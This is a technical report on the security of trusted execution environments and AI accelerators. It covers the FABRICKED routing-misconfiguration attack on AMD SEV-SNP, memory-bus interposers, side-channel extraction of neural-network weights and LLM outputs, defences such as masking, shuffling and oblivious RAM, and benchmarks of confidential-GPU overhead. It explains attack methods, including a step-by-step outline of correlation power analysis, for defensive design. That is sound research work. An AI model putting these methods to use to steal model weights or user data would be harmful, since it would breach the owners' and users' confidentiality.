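The security processor's writes reach memory through the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of an AMD processor. Motherboards differ, so the motherboard's firmware sets some of the fabric's routing rules at startup. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, yet AMD relied on it to signal the security processor to lock the rules once they were set.

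In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that malicious firmware could leave out the request and that the security processor never checked the lock. A second cause was that the fabric applied its device rules before its memory rules when routing the security processor's requests. An attacker could therefore send the table's initial entries to an address where nothing would store them. Setup still reported success, and the table kept whatever contents the host had put there.

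The table also protects its own pages, so a host that chose the initial contents could keep editing it. In one test, the researchers switched a virtual machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read and change its memory. The debug setting was encrypted but had no authentication tag, so altering its ciphertext turned the setting on about half the time. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds to succeed. In another test, they gave a modified virtual machine the attestation measurement of a genuine one, which worked every time.

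The researchers tested only a Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, also refers to "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3. AMD released the fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025, and later for embedded versions. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. Attestation reports show the firmware version, so a customer can refuse machines that lack the patch.

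The firmware fix deals with the missing check. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether the routing order was a hardware bug or deliberate, so correcting it might require a new processor. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that misdirects the security processor's memory accesses, turning it into a confused deputy.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces both attacks to a change in the threat model. AMD designed the fabric for performance and flexibility, and traditional systems trust the firmware and hypervisor that configure it. Confidential computing treats them as potential attackers, but they could still change the routing. SEV-SNP was built into the silicon, but it depended on an older fabric designed under different assumptions.

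Intel also distrusts motherboard firmware, but it uses its own signed code to check the configuration. Johnson and colleagues say that each processor package must check its settings and lock them before SGX can start. That looks like the better design. But Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test Intel's checks because they are undocumented, so the lack of a similar attack is weak evidence that the checks work.

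### Which breaks the makers could repair

| Break | Assumption that failed | Access needed | Fix for chips in use | Maker's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX side channels | Access checks are enough when software shares circuits | Software on the same machine, sometimes with administrator rights | Partial, flaw by flaw | Intel patched specific flaws |
| Battering RAM | Memory that passes a startup check will keep behaving | Brief physical access | An integrity mode, on newer Xeons only | Intel: out of scope |
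| TEE.fail | Nobody watches the ciphertext change | Physical access and control of the operating system | None | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| Fabricked | Untrusted firmware will request the lock | Control of the hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Firmware update | AMD accepted and patched it |

A firmware update could fix Fabricked because the security processor could already set the lock. By contrast, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so TEE.fail will keep working on current processors.

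### What to do differently in an accelerator

Fabricked argues for letting the root of trust finish its own setup. An accelerator also depends on settings that the host may control, such as IOMMU rules and the routes between GPUs. Its security processor should either lock the security-critical settings itself or refuse to enter confidential mode until it has confirmed that they are locked. This becomes harder as systems grow. AMD's fabric already involves dozens of components inside one processor, and a rack with 72 GPUs has many more connections to configure.

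The accelerator should also check that a protection works before reporting that it is on. In the Fabricked attack, AMD's security processor could have read back the table it had just written and found the wrong values. An attacker who redirected the writes to somewhere that stored them might still have passed this check. The H100 has a similar weakness, because a host can tamper with the signal confirming that memory has been erased.

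Battering RAM shows why a single check at startup isn't enough against an attacker who can alter the hardware. With authentication tags, the processor can check data on every read, which is closer to complete mediation.

Accelerator designers have less reason than CPU designers to give up replay protection, because an accelerator that computes its version numbers doesn't need the tree that Intel removed. Without version numbers, intermediate results would be exposed to the kind of comparison that TEE.fail used.

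Designers also need a way to replace keys. SGAxe and TEE.fail both exposed keys used in attestation, and a verifier can't tell a signature forged with a stolen key from a real one. If the only signing key is fixed in the chip's fuses, the maker can revoke it but can't give the chip a new one. Intel instead derives its certified key from a fused secret and the version of the processor's security-critical components, so a security update can produce a new key.

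Replacing a compromised key works after SGAxe because the update also closes the leak. After TEE.fail, the machine's owner could extract the new key as well. Replacing a key also can't recover weights that someone has already copied, so a key server should limit how many machines one compromised key can reach.

### Were physical attacks always out of scope?

After TEE.fail, Intel left its earlier exclusion of such physical attacks unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD said it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

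The reply is accurate. Intel published the limits in 2021, and AMD had listed its own in a technical paper. SEV-SNP and TDX are still useful despite the exclusion, because they are designed to resist attackers who can't put a device inside a guarded server, including most intruders and many dishonest administrators.

But excluding physical attacks fits poorly with the reason people buy TEEs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE separates whoever runs the chip from whoever controls the data, and can keep a cloud provider from seeing what it computes. The provider also owns the building that houses the chip, so a customer who accepts this exclusion still has to trust the provider's physical security and staff, though not its software.

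The gap is widest in networks that anyone can join with their own machine. Chuang and colleagues broke protections in BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, and in Secret, a system for private contracts. Both used TEEs so that participants would not have to trust the machines' operators, but operators have unlimited physical access to their machines.

AI oversight could run into the same problem. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes using Intel TDX and an H100 to give regulators evidence of how a company's model behaves. Its threat model treats the server's software as untrusted but excludes physical attacks. If the company being checked owned the server, it would have a motive to forge the evidence and the physical access to do so.

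In response, some TEE networks check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or plan to accept only particular processors. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify the machines they control. These measures are sensible, but they make security depend on trusting the operator again.

Makers sometimes fix attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another physical attack that AMD considered outside its threat model but patched anyway as an extra layer of defence. Firmware could help against that attack, but it can't help against TEE.fail.

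The vendors had a stronger case when an interposer seemed to cost $170,000. An interposer actually costs $50 to $1,000, so the main barrier is getting into the room, and a state trying to steal a frontier model's weights might get in by recruiting one technician. An accelerator meant to resist such an attacker must either keep its memory inside the package or fully protect the memory outside it. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 does neither, because it stores unencrypted data in separate memory chips. Those chips are soldered to the board, which makes them harder to tap than a module in a socket, but an attacker who tapped them could read the data.

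Makers should also state the exclusion in the attestation report, where a verifier will see it. AMD's reports already include a bit that shows whether a machine has the fix for the other physical attack. An accelerator's report could likewise state whether its outside memory has encryption, authentication tags and version numbers, so that a key server could refuse to send weights to a machine without them.

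## Can an accelerator be stopped from leaking through power and memory traffic?

An accelerator could encrypt everything in its external memory, add authentication tags and version numbers, and still leak information. Its multipliers operate on unencrypted numbers, and the power they draw depends on the values of those numbers. Encryption also leaves the addresses visible, because the memory chip uses them to select which location to read or write.

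Power use depends on data because a digital circuit uses much of its energy when bits change. Overwriting 0000 with 0111 in a register changes three bits, while overwriting it with 0001 changes one. The difference shows up in the chip's supply current and faint electromagnetic radiation. An attacker can record either one without interacting with the chip's software.

### From a recording to a weight

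Researchers call a recording of power or radiation over time a *trace*. In *simple power analysis*, the attacker looks for patterns in the trace's shape, which can be enough to tell where one layer ends and the next begins, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026).

Recovering individual weights takes *correlation power analysis*, which compares many traces with predictions. Suppose the attacker knows the network's inputs and wants one 8-bit weight:

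1. The attacker runs the network on many different inputs and records a trace each time.
2. For each of the 256 possible weights, the attacker calculates what a certain register would hold for every input, and how many of its bits would change.
3. The attacker compares each of the 256 lists of predictions with the power measured at that moment.
4. The correct weight's predictions should match best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight.

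Each trace contains far more noise than signal, so the method needs many traces. The number an attacker needs is therefore a common measure of how well a chip resists the attack.

### What attackers have recovered

Attacks on accelerators have recovered a model's architecture much more often than its weights. Lee and colleagues explain that recovering the architecture requires only passive measurements, and that researchers have done it remotely and on larger commercial accelerators. The recovered architecture contains errors, but an attacker who knows what typical networks look like can correct for them and train a copy that is about as accurate as the original.

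Researchers have also recovered users' inputs, but only simple ones, such as the outline of a handwritten digit or of a medical image on a plain background. Timing can also reveal something about inputs if the accelerator skips multiplications by zero to save time. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* cites an attack that used this shortcut to predict how a model had classified its input.

Weights are harder to get. *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* (Dubey and Aysu) attacked a small network on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) attacked two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tensor cores on the newer of those boards. Tensor cores do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern NVIDIA GPUs.

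| Hardware | Model | Recovered | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | Binary network for 784-pixel images | Weights, four at a time | About 45,000 |
| Jetson Nano | EfficientNetB0, with millions of weights | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
| Jetson Orin Nano | EfficientNetB0 | 316 parameters from one layer | Up to 3 million |
| Jetson Orin Nano, tensor cores | Two-layer image network | All 288 weights of the first layer | 100,000 or 300,000 (the paper gives both averages) |

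None of these attacks recovered a complete commercial model. On the Jetson Nano, collecting the traces took ten days, and each weight then took about six minutes to calculate. At that rate, a million weights would take one machine more than 11 years. But the work is easy to divide among many machines, and *BarraCUDA* suggests that a well-funded company or state could extract the whole model.

Besides calculation time, the attacker faces a larger search in deeper layers with 8-bit weights. Each result there depends on four weights at once, so there are 2³² combinations to test instead of 256. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that set three of the four products to zero. This doesn't work on a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't choose.

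Many companies start from a public model and adapt it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of weights. *Kraken* points out that an attacker would have to extract only that set. This weakens the earlier argument that a model's size protects it.

*Kraken* also measured radiation from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, from a metre away and through glass. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group and wanted the eighth. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates in three tests. They say this isn't yet a practical attack.

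The newest result concerns what users and models write. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe under the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran the same Llama model. They recorded the last step in producing each token, a large multiplication that scores every token in the model's vocabulary. Their attack was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 health and privacy words the model had produced. For words not in its training data, the attack ranked the correct token in its top 100, out of 128,256, 67% of the time.

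The conditions favoured the attacker. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and the model gave two-token replies to a fixed prompt. The test traces came from the same set of recordings as the training traces, so the 97.2% doesn't measure how well the attack would work on another board. The model also ran on the Raspberry Pi's CPU, which does far less in parallel than an accelerator. Still, the attack is a warning for anyone who runs a model locally to keep conversations private.

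NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised customers to prevent physical access. That advice does not help a company that sells its model inside a product, because any buyer can open the product and measure it.

### Masking

The best-understood defence is *masking*. The chip splits each secret value into random pieces, called *shares*, and calculates with the shares instead of the value.

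Suppose a chip wants to multiply the input 5 by the weight 3, using arithmetic modulo 16, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. The chip picks a random number, say 11, as the first share. The second share is 10, because 11 + 10 = 21, which wraps around to 5. The chip multiplies each share separately:

11 × 3 = 33, which wraps around to 1

10 × 3 = 30, which wraps around to 14

1 + 14 = 15 = 5 × 3

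The answer is right, although the chip never used the number 5 in the multiplication. It picks a different random number each time, so each share on its own looks random. An attacker who knows that the input is 5 still doesn't know the shares and can't predict the power use for each possible weight, so step 2 of the correlation attack fails.

Besides multiplying and adding, a typical neural network applies ReLU after most of its sums. This function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To represent negative numbers in four bits, a chip lets 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. The shares 11 and 10 then stand for −5 and −6, which still add up to 5 modulo 16. If the chip applied ReLU to each share separately, it would get 0 and 0, which add up to 0 instead of the correct 5.

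ReLU depends on the sign of the combined value, which neither share reveals. Adding the shares directly to find the sign would put the secret back on the chip's wires, where the attacker could measure it.

*Boolean masking*, which splits a value with XOR instead of addition, makes the sign easier to handle. In binary, 5 is 0101, which the chip could split into 1011 and 1110. The first bit gives the sign, and here it is 1 in both shares. Since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, the number is positive. The chip keeps the sign split too, and feeds its two shares into circuits that apply ReLU without combining them.

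Boolean masking makes addition harder, because a carry from one column to the next depends on several bits at once. Some designs therefore use arithmetic masking for sums and Boolean masking for ReLU, and convert between the two at every layer, which requires another protected circuit. An early design by Dubey and Aysu also leaked through the sums themselves. Ordinary network arithmetic doesn't wrap around as masking requires, and the mismatch exposed the sign. They later redesigned the network to use modular arithmetic throughout, which made masking faster and smaller.

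### Threshold implementation and its cost

Masking can fail in real circuits because signals arrive at a logic gate at slightly different times. The gate's output may flicker before it settles, and its power use may then briefly depend on both shares. *Threshold implementation* is a form of Boolean masking that prevents this by using three shares and never giving any one circuit all three.

Take an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs, a and b, are 1. Each input has three shares, and the circuit produces three output shares:

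c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The circuit for c₁ never receives a₁ or b₁, so it can't reveal a or b however much it flickers. This design needs nine AND gates and six XOR gates to replace a single AND gate, and a multiplier contains many AND gates. Lee and colleagues report that using threshold implementation for the multiply-accumulate circuits raised an accelerator's energy use by a factor of 37.9.

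*A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters and Inputs* (Maji, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) presents a chip that avoids most of this overhead by changing the network as well as the circuit. The network's weights are all powers of two. Multiplying a binary number by 4 just moves its bits two places to the left, and the chip can do this to each share separately, with no AND gates. The restriction had little effect on accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats or epileptic seizures.

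Adding up the results still takes carries and some fresh random bits. The chip gets the random bits from a small cipher that also uses threshold implementation. According to Maji (2022), the whole design uses 5.5 times as much energy as an unprotected version and takes up 64% more area, counting both the logic and the extra memory. By comparison, a chip in Lee's thesis that protects only external memory uses 16.5% more energy per multiply-accumulate operation.

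Simpler masking has lower overhead. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that the product of area and delay rose by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4, depending on the type of adder. That design withstood a *first-order* attack with millions of traces, which uses measurements from one point in the calculation at a time. A *second-order* attack combines measurements of both shares and can defeat two-share masking if the attacker has enough traces.

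### MIT's in-memory computing chip

*In-memory computing* saves energy by doing multiplications inside the memory that holds the weights, but it also creates security problems. Lee and colleagues note that memory cells have a regular layout, which makes their radiation easier to interpret. The weights also stay in the same place for long periods. Such a chip may do thousands or millions of multiplications at once, and any overhead applies to all of them.

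The MIT chip that Ashok described as evidence for early design is of this type. Ashok, Maji and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute Macro*, gave it three defences:

- Boolean masking protects against power and radiation measurements. The chip multiplies with XNOR gates, which can work on each share separately, instead of AND gates, which can't. It also uses only adders whose masked outputs stay evenly random, so it needs less fresh randomness.
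- A lightweight cipher encrypts data that travels between outside memory and the chip.
- The chip derives the cipher's key from tiny random differences that arise in manufacturing. As *Keep It to Yourself* explains, this makes the key virtually impossible to clone.

The designers then attacked their own chip. According to MIT, they recovered no real information after millions of attempts, while an unprotected chip leaked its secrets after about 5,000 samples. That is at least a several-hundredfold improvement, but it doesn't prove that a longer attack would fail. *BarraCUDA* used up to 20 million traces, though on a noisier chip, so a determined attacker might well collect more than a few million. An independent test would also be more convincing than one by the designers.

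### Shuffling

*Shuffling* randomizes the order of the multiplications without changing the numbers. If a multiplication is equally likely at any of 16 moments, only about one trace in 16 shows it where the attacker is looking. The correlation falls by a factor of 16, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of roughly 16 squared, or 256. The attacker can lower that number somewhat by adding up the power at all 16 moments.

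A chip can also choose at random which arithmetic unit does each multiplication, which hinders an attacker who holds a probe over one unit. This shuffling works well with masking. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, it impeded a simple second-order attack because the attacker no longer knew which two moments to combine.

Both defences normally have to be designed into the chip. Google's Edge TPU, for instance, has no conditional instructions and runs only a fixed set of operations, so its owner can't add masked gates or reorder its multiplications. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) partly get around this by changing the model instead of the chip. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job, and randomly pick one version of each layer for every inference. With two versions of each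 of ten layers, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible networks.

To choose the second of three versions without a conditional instruction, the chip multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. Convolutional layers, which are common in image models, need fixed weights on this chip, so for these layers it runs every version and keeps one output, which makes the running time grow with the number of versions. In the strongest setting, a standard statistical test no longer detected a leak in most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. The method doesn't hide the architecture, but it can be added to chips that people already own.

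### Hiding memory traffic

Masking and shuffling inside the chip don't hide the addresses it sends to outside memory, and those addresses can reveal the model's architecture. In theory, *oblivious RAM* solves this completely by making the sequence of addresses independent of what the program is doing.

One common version arranges memory as a tree and gives each block of data a random path from the root to a leaf. To read a block, the chip reads every block on its path, assigns the block it wanted a new random path, and writes the old path back. Someone watching the bus sees only random paths. In a basic version with 25 levels and four blocks at each, reading one block takes 100 reads and 100 writes. An accelerator with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would have only about 40 GB/s of useful bandwidth left. Many models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, so this would make the accelerator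 almost useless.

Lee and colleagues describe lighter methods that try to mislead the attacker:

- The chip mixes up the memory accesses around the end of each layer, so that the boundary is hard to find.
- It splits a layer into smaller ones, so that the attacker counts too many.
- It keeps part of a layer's output on the chip, or sends dummy requests, so that the layer looks smaller or larger than it is.
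- The developer replaces the network with one that has a different structure but does the same job.

In tests, attackers who faced these defences reconstructed the wrong architecture, and their copies performed worse than the original. But unlike oblivious RAM, these defences have no mathematical proof behind them. The tests show only that particular attacks failed, and an attacker who knew which defence a chip used might be able to adjust for it.

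For many accelerators this may be good enough. If the schedule is the same for every input, the addresses reveal the model's design but nothing about its users, which matters little when the architecture is already public. The risk is greater for language models that choose different weights for different tokens, because the addresses could reveal something about the text. A chip with its memory inside the package needs these methods much less.

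### A medical wearable and a data-centre GPU

Masking makes most sense in a device like a heart monitor. The model is sold inside the device, so a competitor can buy a monitor and measure it for weeks. Maji and colleagues also mention classifiers adapted to individual patients, so the weights in a lost or discarded monitor could be private medical information. An attacker is much less likely to measure the monitor while the patient is wearing it.

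The network is small and can use power-of-two weights, and the overhead applies only to the accelerator. If the accelerator uses 2% of the monitor's energy, making it use 5.5 times as much would raise the total by 9%. A medical device maker could reasonably accept that increase.

In a data-centre GPU, arithmetic uses a much larger share of the energy. If that share is half, the same factor of 5.5 would more than triple total energy use. Even that estimate is optimistic, because nobody has shown that a large language model would work as well with power-of-two weights, and Lee and colleagues warn that the savings may not carry over to large models that use floating-point numbers. An attack would also be harder, because a large GPU has many multiprocessors, and *BarraCUDA* suggests that measuring them all might take several probes, placed inside a guarded building.

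Operators of such GPUs would do better to keep attackers from taking measurements. *Kraken* recommends metal shielding, which would stop radiation from reaching a distant antenna, although someone with access to the card could remove the shielding. Operators should also stop tenants from reading precise power figures through software.

Cars, robots and cameras fall between these two cases. Their owners have physical access, as with the wearable, but their models are larger and often have to respond quickly. Shuffling looks like the better compromise for them, with masking only for the weights the company trained itself.

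## What does built-in security cost in speed, power and silicon?

Masking can multiply an accelerator's energy use by 5.5, while CHERI slowed a research GPU by only 1.6%. These figures measure different things, and neither gives the full cost of its protection. A protection can add overhead in six ways:

- The host and accelerator spend extra time each time the host launches a task, however long the task is.
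- A link carries less data per second because the chips at each end must encrypt and decrypt it.
- The accelerator fetches authentication tags, version numbers or dummy data on top of the data it needs.
- Each operation uses more energy.
- Encryption engines and wider registers take up silicon that could have held arithmetic units.
- Engineers have to design the protection, verify it before tape-out and keep other software working with it.

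Most papers combine the first three into one speed figure. Far fewer measure energy, and the performance studies below don't quantify the engineers' work.

### How a fixed delay becomes a percentage

Suppose a protection adds 20 microseconds to every task. A 200-microsecond task takes 10% longer, but a 2-millisecond task takes only 1% longer. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. For a job that takes time T without protection and launches n tasks, each with an extra delay c, the overhead is

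n × c ÷ T

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each of their tests on the same B200 server with confidential computing on and then off. Submitting one task to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with it on and 3.45 with it off. They attribute the extra time, about 12 microseconds, to the encrypted command path.

They then simulated producing one token, which took 181 submissions. Sending these one by one took 2.64 milliseconds without protection and 6.36 with it, or about 20 microseconds extra per submission. When they recorded the sequence beforehand and submitted it as one unit, called a CUDA graph, the overhead fell to 4%. On a machine with eight protected GPUs, the extra delay rose to 31 microseconds per submission, so 12 is best treated as a minimum.

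Real software falls between these extremes. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, records each step in pieces and still makes about 185 submissions per step. With the model Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight requests, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds is close to the 2.22 predicted for 185 submissions at 12 microseconds each. Protection therefore makes each step 50% longer, which lowers throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 33%. Papers use both kinds of percentage, so their figures are easy to confuse.

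### NVIDIA's 98% and the independent tests

In July 2026, NVIDIA claimed that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of unprotected speed. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The tests ran on an HGX B300 server with 4 to 256 requests at a time. Throughput fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. These losses average 4.9% and 2.8%, so "up to 98%" describes the better results.

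NVIDIA used SGLang, another program for running models, with two patches that a customer might not have. It also ran its unprotected baseline without an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a customer who normally uses that option might lose more speed than NVIDIA measured. NVIDIA says it measured how long users wait for the first token, but its results table doesn't include those times.

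Independent results vary much more. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, rented confidential and ordinary H100 machines of the same type from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used a Google cloud machine. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% of the protected speed, which are losses of 15.0% and 17.5% of the unprotected speed.

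| Test | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
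| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |

The gap between 39% and under 1% comes mainly from one software problem. After each step, SGLang copies the new tokens back to the host, normally while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. The patched version moves the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can continue. The patched and unpatched tests used different models, but in another single-GPU measurement the patches cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection.

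Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks small. But they also published the 39% figure, and their explanation agrees with NVIDIA's. Software differences may also explain why Wang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown than Chrapek and colleagues on similar GPUs. However, the two teams also used different host processors, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

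A modest loss of capacity can cause long waits on a busy machine. With 32 requests at once, Wang and colleagues' protected Qwen model had reached its limit, while the unprotected one still had spare capacity. The median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. They suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity on similar machines, then testing with real traffic.

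### Why large batches usually help

In Yin and Wang's tests, matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. A large batch spreads each delay in getting work and data to the GPU over more users. Asad and Grunseid expect the increase in vLLM's step time to fall from 50% to about 15% at the batch sizes companies use in production. Chrapek and colleagues also found smaller losses with larger batches and longer prompts.

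But larger batches can also increase the loss. In NVIDIA's test with short prompts, it rose from 2.0% with four requests to 7.5% with 128. Asad and Grunseid saw a similar rise on eight GPUs and attribute it to encrypted traffic between the GPUs, which makes up a larger share of the work as batches grow.

A fixed delay also causes a larger percentage slowdown on a faster GPU. Yin and Wang report that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. An earlier study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found almost no loss for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an H100, but larger losses on the newer H200. If NVIDIA makes its GPUs faster without shortening the launch delay, the percentage loss will keep rising.

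Protection also slows down loading a model. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB/s from host to GPU without protection and either 3.5 or about 10 GB/s with it, depending on the test. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, and adding more threads did not speed it up. This matters mainly for services that often switch models rather than keeping one loaded. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with the default software.

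### Why training across several GPUs is harder

In *data-parallel* training, every GPU has a copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then have to combine their *gradients*, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. In a common method called ring all-reduce, each GPU passes pieces of its gradients to the next:

1. Over n − 1 steps, the GPUs add up the pieces as they travel around the ring.
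2. Over another n − 1 steps, they pass the finished sums around so that every GPU has them all.
3. At every step, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives.

Each GPU therefore encrypts or decrypts 4 × (n − 1) times per exchange, where n is the number of GPUs. That is 12 times with four GPUs and 28 with eight. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 142 such exchanges in each training step of the language model GPT2-XL, which comes to 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per GPU with four GPUs.

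By one estimate, encryption made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average across six models, and 41.6 times slower for GPT2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. The number of messages fell from 145 to 9, while the overhead per message rose by only 60%.

The team measured these figures with its own encryption programs running on the GPUs, not with NVIDIA's product, because NVIDIA had not released the drivers for protected training across several GPUs. On a single H100, the team's results came within 16% of NVIDIA's system, but that test involved no traffic between GPUs. The count of encryptions still shows why many small messages are a problem, and the 41.6 figure shows how badly software encryption can handle them.

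Encryption built into the Blackwell GPUs performs much better. Asad and Grunseid found that it lengthened a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, an overhead of 13%. The overhead was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. It rose to 24% for the first model when some of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers.

They trace this overhead to encrypted NVLink traffic. In their all-reduce test on four GPUs, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a drop of 16%, although the paper gives 10%. Transfers at the lower speed take about 19% longer. A job that spends a tenth of its time waiting for them takes 2% longer overall, and one that spends half its time waiting takes almost 10% longer.

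Inference spends less time waiting if the answers are long, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt but little for each new token. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, throughput fell by 14.4% for 256-token answers but only about 3% for 2,048-token answers. Running the model on four GPUs instead cut the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the speed, while freeing the other four GPUs.

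None of these tests covers training across many servers, which the largest models need. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must go through the host CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for this route, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. Anyone planning to train a frontier model in confidential mode would need to test this first.

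### Power, memory and silicon

Only Asad and Grunseid give measured power for confidential computing on GPUs. They conclude that it doesn't increase energy use because a waiting GPU draws less power. But a GPU that draws less power while producing far fewer tokens can still use more energy for each one. Dividing their power readings by throughput gives the energy per token:

| Model on one B200 | Requests at once | Power, off → on | Energy per token, off → on |
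|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 16 | 577 → 545 W | 0.483 → 0.469 J |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 64 | 728 → 712 W | 0.276 → 0.275 J |
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 64 | 687 → 543 W | 0.062 → 0.080 J |

The conclusion holds for Nemotron, which lost less than 3% of its throughput. But Qwen3-8B used 29% more energy per token, because the GPU still drew 543 watts while it spent much of its time waiting. The readings appear to cover only the GPU, so they would miss the energy the host's CPU uses for encryption.

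The driver reserves only 700 MB of memory, about 0.4% of the B200's 183 GB. None of these studies reports how much silicon NVIDIA's security processors and encryption engines take up, so we can't tell from the studies how many arithmetic units a buyer gives up.

Confidential mode also makes engineers' work harder. NVIDIA turns off detailed profiling and some timers because they could leak information. Software that used those timers to choose the fastest GPU program could then choose a slower one, so engineers had to switch it to a different clock. Percentage figures for overhead don't include this extra work.

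### Choosing the schedule and the protection together

After choosing a protection, designers can still reduce its overhead by changing how they schedule the accelerator's work. *Obsidian* (Banerjee, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that chooses the schedule and the protection's settings together. The tool extends the idea behind SecureLoop, which matches tiles to authentication blocks.

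The simulated accelerator encrypts and checks data in off-chip memory, and clears secrets from on-chip memory between users. It also has a *traffic shaper*, which sends memory requests at a constant rate so that an attacker can't identify layers by how heavily they use memory. The shaper sends a fake request when the accelerator has nothing to request, and makes some requests wait when there are too many.

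A fast rate wastes energy on fake requests, while a slow one delays layers that need a lot of data. For a layer limited by arithmetic, Obsidian calculates the lowest rate that won't delay it:

rate = (D + E + G) ÷ R

D is the data the layer needs, E is the extra data the chip must read to check whole blocks, G is the authentication tags, and R is the layer's running time. A change in tile shape or block size changes all four, so choosing each setting separately can miss the best combination. Obsidian searches in four steps:

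1. It finds up to 16 fast schedules for each layer.
2. For each schedule, it tries authentication blocks from 64 bytes to 4 KB and keeps the size that causes the least memory traffic.
3. It combines the layers into 40 candidate schedules for the whole model, each with a single shaper rate, and looks for the lowest product of energy and time.
4. It runs the candidates in a detailed simulator and replaces fake requests with data that later layers will need.

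An attacker measuring the traffic still sees the same constant rate, but more of the requests now do useful work.

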